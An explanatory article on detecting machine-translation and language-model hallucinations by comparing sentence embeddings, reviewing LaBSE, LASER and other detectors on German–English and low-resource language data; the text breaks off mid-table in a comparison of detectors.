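# Detecting hallucinations by comparing embeddings: how it works and where it fails in low-resource languages and out-of-domain text

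## How comparing embeddings is used to flag hallucinations

Embedding-based hallucination detection methods check text written by a language model or machine translation system for hallucinations, which are content that the source does not support. The source is the text the output should be faithful to, such as a sentence to translate, a retrieved document or a passage the user supplied. A separate model, the encoder, turns the source and the output into vectors called embeddings, and a program measures the distance between them. A large distance counts as a sign of hallucination. The check requires no human-written reference answer and no access to the internals of the model that produced the text.

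According to Alansari and Luqman's (2025) survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, the method assumes that a faithful output should lie close in meaning to its source in a shared embedding space. They warn that performance can drop on out-of-domain data and in low-resource languages, but cite only one study for this. They attribute the drop partly to attention patterns inside the generating model, which a separate encoder does not use. The survey does not establish how large the drop is or what causes it.

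### Unsupported and untrue

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to translation research of 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the input sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any statement that the document does not support, even a true one. Many researchers now use it for fluent text that is factually wrong. These definitions can conflict. In the paper's example, a model reads a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on open-ended questions might not, because it is true.

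*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for language models, attributes the confusion to unclear use of the word "source". It distinguishes factuality, which is agreement with established world knowledge, from hallucination, which is disagreement with the source. It also counts the model's training data as a source. Comparing embeddings can't test that part of the definition, because no one can reduce a training corpus to a single vector and compare an answer with it.

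A detector that compares embeddings checks an answer only against a reference text. If a retrieved document contains a mistake and the answer repeats it, the answer is faithful to the document but false, and the vectors lie close together. An answer can also be true but unsupported by the reference text. Alansari and Luqman describe a model that names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may well be true but is not in the reference text. Researchers call an unverifiable addition like this an extrinsic hallucination, and a direct contradiction of the source an intrinsic one. A study that labels answers by whether they are factually wrong therefore tests the method on something it was not built to detect.

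### How an encoder learns where to put a sentence

Developers train an encoder on pairs of texts that mean the same thing: paraphrases if it should handle one language, translations if it should handle many. LaBSE, an encoder from Google that many multilingual studies use, is a good example of the procedure. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*, gave the model 4,096 translation pairs at a time. For each sentence, the model had to rank the true translation above the 4,095 other translations in the batch. Training lowered this quantity:

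loss = −log [ e^(s − m) / ( e^(s − m) + Σ e^(sₙ) ) ]

Here s is the similarity between a sentence and its true translation, and each sₙ is its similarity to one of the other translations. When s is much larger than every sₙ, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. The margin m, set to 0.3, lowers the true translation's score during training, so s has to exceed every sₙ by a clear amount.

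Feng and colleagues ran this in both directions over a corpus of 6 billion translation pairs. Training pulls an English sentence towards both its German and Hindi translations, so the languages come to share one space. The resulting model, LaBSE, covers 109 languages. It also did well at finding English translations for more than 30 languages that had no text in the training data, which is evidence that encoders don't fail on every unfamiliar language.

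The competitors in the batch matter as much as the pairs. They are other sentences from the corpus, mostly on unrelated topics. To tell the right translation from 4,095 sentences about football, recipes and tax law, a model needs the topic and rough content, but rarely the date. Feng and colleagues tried harder competitors, known as hard negatives, and found no further gain.

Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, had more success with them. They asked a language model to write near-copies of sentences with one detail changed. For "It was carrying a special mission unit", one copy added "not" and another had 12 units. They then trained their encoder, built at Meta, to move the copies' embeddings away from the original's. This ought to make the newest encoders more sensitive to small errors than LaBSE is. However, Janeiro and colleagues tested their encoder on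 translation search, classification and translation, but not on hallucination detection.

A low-resource language is one with little text, and especially little translated text, to train models on. This shortage limits training on translations, and most cross-lingual encoders cover no more than 100 to 200 languages. Janeiro and colleagues reach 4,200 language varieties by freezing an encoder that already handles 200 languages, then training a second one to give a sentence in a new language the same vector that the frozen encoder gives to its translation. This still requires some translations, which for the languages with the least data come from collections such as Bible texts and the multilingual dictionary PanLex.

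A news item or medical leaflet in such a language is then likely to be out-of-domain as well. Out-of-domain text differs in subject, style or kind of error from the text used to train the encoder or set the threshold. The two difficulties in the survey's warning often occur together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a detector to fail.

### Cosine similarity and the threshold

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

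cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the product of their lengths, so only their directions affect the result. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the source is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the first output is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the second output is (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the source's cosine with the first output is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96, and with the second it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36. Subtracting each cosine from 1 gives a discrepancy score of 0.04 for the first output and 0.64 for the second.

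Someone has to choose a threshold for flagging outputs. If the rule flags any output with a cosine below 0.65 (a discrepancy above 0.35), it flags the second output but not the first.

Suppose a source gives a bridge's opening date as 14 May 1932 and the answer gives it as 14 May 1952. The wording is otherwise almost the same, so assume the embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The answer passes easily, although its only informative claim is wrong.

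Real encoders can give high similarity scores to sentences that disagree on a date. *Low-Resource NMT* (2025), a study of translation for the languages of Hong Kong, searched the Chinese and Cantonese editions of Wikipedia for sentences that translate each other. Some of the pairs that scored above 0.90 differed in the year (1840 versus 1842) or the day (27 versus 3 February 2017). The study found no such mismatches in samples above 0.93, so it set its threshold there. That was sensible for collecting training data, where good pairs can be discarded. A hallucination detector with the same threshold would flag every faithful output that scored 0.92 because it was worded a little freely.

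### Which texts to compare

The simplest variant embeds the whole source and the whole output, then computes the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) used it on single translated sentences in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*. They define a hallucination as a translation detached from its source, so its embedding should be far from the source's.

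In longer texts, one vector represents many claims, so a single invented sentence can go unnoticed. A second variant splits both texts into sentences and compares each output sentence with the source sentence that matches it best. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that this finer comparison detects more, though it did not study hallucinations. It compares the reasoning that six language models wrote for the same questions in seven languages. Of the pairs in the top quarter by whole-answer cosine similarity, between 52.1% and 67.3% fell outside the top quarter when sentences and steps were matched one by one. Bilingual annotators, who worked on two language pairs without seeing the scores, agreed with the matched comparison. The two measures used different encoders, which may account for some of the disagreement between them.

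Other variants don't need a source. One collects several answers from the model to the same question and groups them by meaning. If ten answers fall into six groups rather than one, the model is probably guessing. Semantic entropy, the best-known score of this type, is zero when all answers share a group and rises as they spread out. Alansari and Luqman point out that this method misses confident errors, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

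*InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) checks an answer by trying to reconstruct the question from it. A model first answers a question, such as who acted in a certain film. One or more models then guess the question from the answer, five times each. An encoder embeds the original question and all the guesses, and the method flags the answer if their average cosine similarity is below 0.91. The idea is that an invented cast list won't lead back to the right film. However, a mostly correct list with one invented actor does, and the paper reports that the method misses such answers, much like the earlier example of the wrong date. The paper's labels record whether an answer was factually wrong.

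Studies often test these detectors against methods that do not compare embeddings. Internal methods use the generating model's own probabilities, attention or activations. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier takes two texts together and predicts whether the first entails the second. An LLM judge is a large language model asked directly whether the source supports the output. NLI classifiers and LLM judges process both texts together, so they can check a date in one against a date in the other, whereas an encoder compresses each text separately, before it is known which details will matter.

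### How to grade a detector

A made-up example with eight outputs can illustrate the usual measures. Three of the outputs are hallucinations and five are faithful, and the detector flags any output with a discrepancy above 0.35.

| Output | Discrepancy score | Truth | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | faithful | no |
| B | 0.12 | faithful | no |
| C | 0.19 | faithful | no |
| D | 0.26 | hallucination | no |
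| E | 0.30 | faithful | no |
| F | 0.42 | faithful | yes |
| G | 0.48 | hallucination | yes |
| H | 0.69 | hallucination | yes |

Coverage, also called recall, is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, here two of three, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of faithful outputs that it flags, here one of five, or 20%. Both figures are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags every output has perfect coverage but a false positive rate of 100%.

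The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four kinds of outcome in one number from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. Write TP for flagged hallucinations, FP for flagged faithful outputs, FN for missed hallucinations and TN for faithful outputs that pass. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[ (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ]

and the table gives (2 × 4 − 1 × 1) / √(3 × 3 × 5 × 5) = 7/15, or 0.47.

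AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination has a higher discrepancy score than a randomly chosen faithful output, and random guessing gives 0.5. The three hallucinations (D, G and H) and five faithful outputs form 15 pairs. G and H score higher than all five faithful outputs, while D scores higher than only A, B and C. The hallucination therefore scores higher in 13 of the 15 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.87.

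A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Dale and colleagues note that hallucinations are very rare in machine translation. If 1,000 translations include ten hallucinations, a detector with the same 67% coverage and 20% false positive rate would catch about seven of them and raise 198 false alarms.

### Score shift and score overlap

Adding 0.30 to every score in the table puts all eight outputs above 0.35, so all of them are flagged. The false positive rate rises to 100% and the flags become useless, but the order of the outputs doesn't change, so AUROC is still 0.87. This is an example of score shift, in which all scores move up or down in a new language or domain. The old threshold then gives wrong results, although the ranking may not change, and a new threshold corrects the shift. Score overlap is a worse problem because faithful and hallucinated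 outputs get the same scores, so no threshold can separate them.

Real cases tend to mix the two. For example, a detector might flag translations with a cosine similarity below 0.65. In one language, correct translations might average 0.85 and hallucinations 0.40, so the threshold falls between them. In a second language, correct translations might average only 0.55 while hallucinations stay at 0.40, so the detector would flag the typical correct translation. Whether a new threshold would help depends on how widely scores vary around those averages. The figures below assume bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of either 0.05 or 0.15.

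| Language | Standard deviation | Threshold (cosine) | Coverage | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.65 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.65 | 100% | 98% | 0.98 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.475 | 93% | 7% | 0.98 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.65 | 95% | 75% | 0.76 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.475 | 69% | 31% | 0.76 |

When scores in the second language have narrow scatter, nearly all of the problem comes from a shift in the scores, and moving the threshold to 0.475 cuts the false positive rate from 98% to 7%. When the scatter is wide, the same change reduces false positives but misses more hallucinations. AUROC distinguishes the two cases if it is calculated separately for each language. When languages are pooled, correct outputs from one language can rank below hallucinations from another, so a shift alone can lower AUROC even if the ranking within each language is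 unchanged.

Cosine scores shift from one encoder to another, even within English. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The encoders ordered the pairs about equally well, but a cut-off of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 (out of 1) with one encoder and 0.189 with another. Tacheny then fitted an increasing function for each encoder to convert its cosines into human ratings. With the converted scores, a cut-off of 0.8 picked out similar pairs with a precision of roughly 79% to 86%, depending on the encoder, compared with 29% to 73% for the raw scores. However, the converted scores did not match human ratings on two datasets that people had rated under other instructions.

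Language pairs differ in the same way. For each pair, Sun and colleagues measured a floor, the average LaBSE cosine between unrelated sentences, and a ceiling, a high cosine between sentences and their translations. On one set of yes/no questions, the floors ranged from 0.157 to 0.381. If the pairs with the lowest and highest floors both had a ceiling of 0.95, a raw cosine of 0.50 would be 43% of the way from floor to ceiling for the first pair and 21% for the second.

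*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) reports a similar spread for Wikipedia articles on concepts with little cultural content. The average discrepancy between two language editions' articles on the same concept was 0.107 for Persian and Indonesian and 0.389 for Hindi and Chinese. The articles are not translations of each other, so some of that gap may reflect real differences in content. Still, a discrepancy of 0.30 would be nearly three times the average for Persian and Indonesian but below the average for Hindi and Chinese.

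Some people who filter translated text set thresholds by language or translation direction. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) describes a filter with a separate threshold for every translation direction. Janeiro and colleagues calibrate thresholds by language on Bible verses, and use a lax threshold of 0.25 where they have no verses.

A single threshold sometimes works across languages. In *Align and Shine* (2026), a study that matches sentences with their simplified versions in five languages, the best LaBSE thresholds mostly fell between 0.60 and 0.67. The threshold varied more with the encoder than with the language. BGE-M3, another multilingual encoder, needed 0.70 to 0.78 in most cases. *Few-shot Controllable Style Transfer for Low-Resource Multilingual Settings* (2021) applied a LaBSE cut-off of 0.65 to sentence pairs that human judges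 had found to mean roughly the same. It kept 97.4% of them in Hindi, 96.1% in Bengali, 94.6% in Kannada and 90.6% in Telugu. These figures imply false positive rates of 2.6% in Hindi and 9.4% in Telugu, so the cut-off would raise more than three times as many false alarms in Telugu but still be usable.

A change in the kind of text can hurt detection more than a change of language. Yehuda and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.91 using pairs of similar and dissimilar questions from the website Quora. As a baseline, they applied the same encoder and threshold directly to a question and its answer. On film questions answered by Llama-2, an open model from Meta, this baseline ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.770. But its balanced accuracy (the average of coverage and the share of correct answers that pass) was 0.501, about the same as chance. Almost every answer must have landed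 on the same side of the threshold, because a question and its answer are less alike than two versions of one question. Their backward method compares questions with questions, and the same threshold gave it a balanced accuracy of 0.813 when three models guessed the questions.

Scores for right and wrong sentence pairs can overlap within a single language pair. *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (2018) gives an example in which a wrong pair has a higher cosine than a right one, because some sentences have high cosines with all their neighbours. The paper proposes scoring each candidate by how far its cosine stands out from those of its nearest neighbours, which changes the ranking itself. Dale and colleagues found that scores from LASER, an older encoder, overlapped for hallucinations and correct translations, while LaBSE separated the same translations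 well.

The most extreme case is Kokborok, a Tibeto-Burman language of Northeast India that is absent from LaBSE's training data. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) reports LaBSE scores for 24,999 machine-made translation pairs, with a mean cosine of 0.287 and a standard deviation of 0.216. A threshold of 0.6 would have kept one pair in ten. Manual inspection found acceptable translations at every score level, including below 0.1. Unrelated sentences averaged above 0.1 in every language pair that Sun and colleagues measured. The Kokborok test had no set of known hallucinations, so AUROC can't be calculated. But if acceptable translations can score as low as unrelated sentences, a threshold low enough to keep them would also keep nearly everything else.

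## German–English translation: where sentence similarity worked

Much of embedding comparison's reputation as a hallucination detector comes from a 2022 experiment by Dale and colleagues at Meta. They scored German-to-English translations by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of source and output. With LaBSE as the encoder, this worked better than any detector they compared it with, including two that used a human reference translation. The translation system was small by current standards, with about 77 million parameters, and handled only one language pair. Several details of the experiment made hallucinations easier to detect than they usually are.

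### The translations

The data came from Guerreiro, Voita and Martins's *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022). They took 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs, trained a translation model on two thirds of them and had it translate the German side of the rest. Earlier studies had put the rate of hallucinations in such conditions at 0.2% to 2%, so translators checking a random sample would have found very few. They therefore ran ten existing detection methods over the translations. For each method they aimed to take the 250 worst-scoring translations and another 250 from roughly the worst 0.4%, and they ended up with 3,415 translations in total. Dale and colleagues give the size of the original pool as 1.8 million, while Guerreiro and colleagues describe about 1.3 million after removing noisy sentence pairs.

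Two professional translators labelled the set, distinguishing three types of hallucination. A fully detached translation has nothing to do with its source. For example, the model translated a German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and enjoying the view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." A strongly detached translation keeps some link to its source. In one case, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm. An oscillatory translation repeats words or phrases without reason.

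Guerreiro and colleagues count 294 hallucinations, of which 118 are fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory. Dale and colleagues count 323 hallucinations and 1,044 lesser errors. Both groups count the same 2,048 translations as correct, so the 29 extra hallucinations in Dale and colleagues' count must be translations that Guerreiro and colleagues treat as ordinary errors.

The labels do not count wrong names, wrong dates or omissions as hallucinations. A wrong name or date is excluded because it is still an attempt to translate part of the source. Saying the bridge opened in 1952 instead of 1932 would therefore count as a lesser error, and a detector would not be penalized for missing it.

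### The detectors

Dale and colleagues tested two encoders, LaBSE and LASER2, a newer version of LASER.

Their third external detector, XNLI, is an NLI classifier trained on examples in 15 languages. Dale and colleagues ran it in both directions and multiplied the two probabilities:

score = P(source entails translation) × P(translation entails source)

A good translation should entail its source and follow from it, so both probabilities should be high.

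The main internal baseline was sequence log-probability, which had been the best reference-free method in the original dataset study. It averages the log-probability that the translation model gave to each of the L words or word pieces in its own output:

score = (1/L) Σ log P(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁, source)

A low value means that the model had low confidence in its output. A second internal method, ALTI, estimates how much each output word depends on the source sentence and how much on the words already generated. The comparison also included COMET-QE, a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation, and COMET, a similar model that also uses a human reference translation.

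### What they found

The table gives AUROC and precision at 90% coverage, which is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations at the strictest threshold that catches 90% of hallucinations.

| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
| XNLI | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |
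| ALTI | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| COMET (uses a reference) | 0.834 | 19.2% | 0.877 | 12.6% |
| Sequence log-probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| LASER | 0.794 | 14.4% | 0.912 | 20.8% |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |

LaBSE's AUROC is 0.917, but its precision is only 25.9% at the threshold that catches 90% of the 323 hallucinations. A reader would have to check about 1,120 flagged translations, or almost four for every hallucination found, and some 830 would be false alarms. Log-probability would flag about 2,090 to catch the same share, and about one in seven would be a hallucination. In a random sample of the translations, the rate would be about one in eleven. LaBSE's flags therefore help, but someone would still have to read the flagged translations before acting on them.

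The ratio of false alarms to correct flags would be worse on everyday output, because hallucinations make up 9.5% of this set but perhaps 0.2% of ordinary translations. If the false positive rate stayed at 27%, there would be about 150 false alarms for every correct flag. The true number is probably lower. The set includes correct translations only if some detector gave them a suspicious score, and ordinary correct translations should be easier to recognize as correct.

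How the translations were selected also affects the ranking of the detectors. Log-probability and COMET-QE were among the ten selection methods, so the set deliberately includes translations that they score badly, some of which are correct. LaBSE wasn't used to find such translations, which probably makes it look better relative to log-probability. This shouldn't affect its comparison with LASER or XNLI, which weren't used for selection either.

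A second group, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, got nearly the same figures for LaBSE on the same data. Their 2022 paper, *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, reports an AUROC of 0.917 and a false positive rate of 26.9% at 90% coverage. Their own detector, which looks for unusual attention patterns inside the translation model, reached an AUROC of 0.872. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports another detector that uses the translation model's internal workings. It beat classifiers built on large pre-trained models, on German–English data among others.

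Dale and colleagues also used the score to repair translations. They took 200 source sentences, had the model produce ten alternative translations of each by randomly disabling parts of the network, and kept the alternative with the highest LaBSE similarity. Annotators from their team judged 53% of the original translations and 16% of the replacements to be hallucinations. Choosing by COMET-QE or ALTI instead gave a hallucination rate of 22%. This method needs no threshold because it only ranks translations of the same source sentence.

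### Why LaBSE beat LASER

LaBSE was the best hallucination detector overall, while LASER, which gives the same kind of score, did worse than log-probability on AUROC. Dale and colleagues attribute the difference to training, because they think LaBSE's ranking task teaches it to order translations by how bad they are. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that LASER2 was instead trained using the cosine similarity between sentence encodings. That would bring the encodings of translations close together without ranking anything. They dropped this description from the published version, where they say only that LASER's training does not encourage such an ordering.

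The first description probably confused LASER2 with its successors, the LASER3 encoders, which are trained with the cosine objective to reproduce LASER2's vectors. Heffernan, Çelebi and Schwenk (2022) introduced the name LASER2 in *Bitext Mining Using Distilled Sentence Representations for Low-Resource Languages* for an encoder trained much like the original LASER. The original LASER learned by translating. Its encoder turns a sentence into 1,024 numbers, and a decoder has to write the translation from those numbers without being told the source language (*A Comparison of Architectures and Pretraining Methods for Contextualized Multilingual Word Embeddings*, 2019). Sentences with the same meaning therefore tend to get similar vectors, but unrelated sentences only need vectors different enough for the decoder to produce different translations, which doesn't require a low cosine similarity.

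The training objective is a plausible explanation, although "ordering by severity" overstates what LaBSE was trained to do. Its training marked each candidate only as right or wrong. Most of the wrong candidates were fluent text about something else, as fully detached hallucinations are. Guerreiro and colleagues explain their LaBSE result in a similar way. A test by Feng and colleagues also fits this explanation. On English sentence pairs that people had rated from unrelated to equivalent, LaBSE's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.728, compared with 0.825 for an earlier Google encoder. Feng and colleagues suspect that training on translations made LaBSE good at recognising equivalence but less good at judging degrees of overlap.

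COMET-QE's failure also fits this account. It was barely better than chance at detecting fully detached hallucinations, the easiest kind to detect. Dale and colleagues suggest that the training data for such models contains too few very bad translations. Its successor CometKiwi, whose training data included hallucinations, reached an AUROC of 0.870 on the full set in the second group's test.

Still, LaBSE and LASER2 differ in architecture and training data as well as in objective. LaBSE had about 6 billion training pairs, whereas Heffernan and colleagues list 220 million training examples for LASER2. Feng and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same model with and without the margin in the ranking loss. When they searched United Nations documents for the translation of a given sentence, the model ranked the right one first 66.7% of the time without the margin and 86.9% with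 it. This shows that changing the loss alone can substantially improve an encoder's ability to find translations, though that is a different task from detecting hallucinations.

### Partial hallucinations, repetitions and omissions

Dale and colleagues plotted each detector's scores separately for full hallucinations, partial ones, lesser errors and correct translations. Only LaBSE separated them in a clear order, with full hallucinations lowest, partial (strongly detached) ones in the middle and translations without hallucinations highest. LASER's distributions peaked in the same order but overlapped so much that the score was of little use. LASER handles German and English well, so scores can overlap even when an encoder has enough training text. XNLI's scores clustered near 0 and 1, which separates full hallucinations from correct translations but does little to distinguish the cases in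 between.

A clear order is not the same as a clean separation. Dale and colleagues concede that none of their methods separated partial hallucinations well from correct translations. The second group's results by type show how uneven LaBSE's performance was:

| Type of hallucination | Number | LaBSE, AUROC | LaBSE, false positive rate at 90% coverage | CometKiwi, false positive rate at 90% coverage |
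|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 118 | 0.989 | 0.5% | 33.7% |
| Strongly detached | 90 | 0.897 | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Oscillatory | 86 | 0.846 | 50.3% | 23.8% |

Inconsistent labels may explain some of the trouble with strongly detached translations. The two translators agreed only moderately on this type (kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.45), but almost perfectly on the other two (0.89 and 0.86).

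Repetitions are harder to detect for a different reason. One translation in the set describes something as "flexible and unmistakable in design and design", where the German has two different nouns. The translation keeps nearly all of the content, so little moves its embedding away from the source's. Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that repeated words often don't change a sentence's embedding enough. CometKiwi did much better on this type, and a program that counts repeated phrases can catch the severe cases without an encoder.

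LaBSE also gave low scores to many translations that left something out. Cosine similarity is the same whichever text comes first, so it can't distinguish a translation that drops half of its source from one that adds an invented half to a short source. XNLI flagged even more of these omissions because it multiplies the entailment probabilities in both directions. If the source entails a shortened translation with probability 0.95, but the translation entails the full source with probability only 0.05, the score is 0.0475, as low as that of many hallucinations. These flags count as false alarms in the tables above, although an editor might find them useful. LaBSE and LASER both missed most other lesser errors.

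### The conditions behind the result

LaBSE was trained on both German and English, which are among the languages with the most translated text. Feng and colleagues measured its precision at 92.3% and its recall at 92.7% on a standard test of finding translations among unpaired German and English sentences. The translations checked for hallucinations were also single sentences, like LaBSE's training examples, so each vector had to represent only one sentence rather than a whole page of claims.

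The errors were gross, and some were repeated many times. The 118 fully detached hallucinations consist of only 44 different translations, and the line about the friendly staff appears as the translation of several unrelated sources. A detector can therefore get much of its score by handling a few stock sentences well.

The evaluation also didn't require choosing a threshold in advance. AUROC doesn't use one, and the threshold for 90% coverage comes from the labels of the same translations it is tested on. Score shift therefore could not hurt LaBSE's results. A LaBSE threshold carried over from another language pair might have performed worse on the same 3,415 translations.

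Dale and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their study: it covers one translation direction, one dataset and one model, and its encoders must know both languages. Guerreiro and colleagues offer some early evidence that the pattern holds more widely. They repeated their comparison on translations from Romanian and from Nepali, a low-resource language that LaBSE covers, and report similar trends. However, they had no hallucination labels for these languages and derived them from general quality ratings. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) later used proper labels to test the methods in 18 translation directions, including some with Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, where detection was much worse.

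## Eighteen translation directions: the drop for Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba

HalOmi, the 2023 dataset from Dale and colleagues, covers 18 translation directions. Ten are between English and Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian or Spanish, which have plenty of translated text. Six are between English and Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba, and two are between Spanish and Yoruba. LaBSE again did well in the ten high-resource directions. In the six low-resource directions with English, it did no better overall than the translation model's own log-probability, and the NLI classifier was close to chance.

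### Choosing and labelling the translations

All the translations come from a small, 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's open translation model for 200 languages. Dale and colleagues gave it clean sentences from FLORES, a standard multilingual test set. In some directions they added noisy user comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, because they expected few hallucinations in high-resource languages on clean text alone. They also barred the model from repeating any sequence of four tokens (words or word pieces), so the long repetitions that LaBSE often missed in the German–English set should be rare here.

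Translations were selected for annotation in three ways. For Kashmiri to English, 40 sentence pairs were drawn at random, 54 came from a draw that favoured suspicious scores, and 57 were the worst according to the detectors. After filtering, each direction had between 144 and 197 annotated pairs.

For each language, one professional translator annotated and another reviewed. Under the guidelines, a word is hallucinated if nothing in the source corresponds to it. It is a mistranslation if some source word belongs to the same category, has a related meaning, or could plausibly have led to the wrong word. A wrong year would therefore count as a mistranslation, since it replaces another year, so such errors are not labelled as hallucinations in HalOmi, just as they weren't in the German–English data.

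The severity of a hallucination depends on how many words are invented. A word-level hallucination has one or two invented words, a partial one has at least three, and in a full one every word is invented except perhaps one or two. Omissions have the same levels, based on how many source words are left untranslated. The annotators also marked translations that were garbled or in the wrong language, and Dale and colleagues discarded these.

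Counting words is a crude way to measure severity, as Dale and colleagues acknowledge. In one English–Spanish example, the model expanded "Speaker of the House" to name the House of Representatives in full. The extra words count as a hallucination, although few readers would object to them, and the LaBSE similarity is 0.96. In another, the model translated "Bye," as "Hasta luego, amigo", adding the word "amigo", and the similarity is 0.63. The correct translation of "Jeez" as "Dios mío" scored 0.48, so any threshold that flags the added "amigo" also flags this correct translation.

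### Scoring four levels of severity

Ordinary AUROC compares two groups, but HalOmi labels translations at four levels, from no hallucination to full hallucination. Dale and colleagues therefore take every pair of translations with different labels and count how often the detector gives the worse translation the more suspicious score. Suppose a set has three faithful translations and one each with a word-level, partial and full hallucination. That makes 12 pairs with different labels. A detector that swaps only the partial and full hallucinations gets 11 pairs right and scores 0.92. One that ranks the word-level hallucination as less suspicious than all three faithful translations gets nine right and scores 0.75. Guessing still scores about 0.5, and with only two levels the measure is the same as AUROC.

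The comparison includes LaBSE, the XNLI classifier, COMET-QE and sequence log-probability from the earlier study. LASER now uses the LASER3 encoders. ALTI is tested in its original form and in a source-side variant that estimates how much the model used each source word, which should help to find omissions. Dale and colleagues also tested the attention-based detector that reached 0.872 on German–English, and BLASER-QE, a newer detector that predicts translation quality from embeddings.

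The table shows how well each detector ranked translations when the label was the worse of the hallucination level and the omission level.

| Detector | High-resource mean | Low-resource mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLASER-QE | 0.85 | 0.79 | −0.06 |
| LaBSE | 0.83 | 0.67 | −0.16 |
| XNLI | 0.79 | 0.52 | −0.27 |
| LASER | 0.76 | 0.65 | −0.11 |
| ALTI, source-side | 0.72 | 0.65 | −0.07 |
| COMET-QE | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 |
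| Sequence log-probability | 0.69 | 0.67 | −0.02 |
| Attention-based | 0.65 | 0.61 | −0.04 |
| ALTI | 0.62 | 0.67 | +0.05 |

The means hide large differences between directions, especially for LaBSE.

| Direction | LaBSE | LASER | XNLI | BLASER-QE | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Yoruba | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| English to Kashmiri | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
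| Yoruba to English | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Manipuri to English | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| English to Manipuri | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Kashmiri to English | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Spanish to Yoruba | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Yoruba to Spanish | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

A new threshold wouldn't improve these results. Dale and colleagues calculated them separately for each direction, so the drop reflects overlap between the scores of hallucinations and other translations rather than a shift in the scores as a whole.

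Manipuri to English gives the clearest evidence that the encoder is at fault. LaBSE reached only 0.60 there, while BLASER-QE got 0.83 and log-probability 0.81 on the same translations with the same labels. The errors were therefore detectable, even from sentence embeddings, which BLASER-QE uses. Kashmiri to English is harder to interpret because even the best detector reached only 0.70. Dale and colleagues suspect that most of the external models were trained on too little relevant text. LaBSE's training languages include Yoruba but not Kashmiri or Manipuri. This is consistent with its good score for English to Yoruba but doesn't explain its 0.77 for English to Kashmiri.

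### Hallucinations without the omissions

The change of language has almost no visible effect on log-probability's joint scores, but it does affect the separate scores for hallucinations. *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) lists these separate scores by direction, alongside results for the paper's own detector, a word aligner also called OTTAWA.

| Detector | High-resource mean | Low-resource mean | English to Kashmiri | Kashmiri to English | Yoruba to English |
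|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLASER-QE | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ALTI | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Sequence log-probability | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| OTTAWA | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
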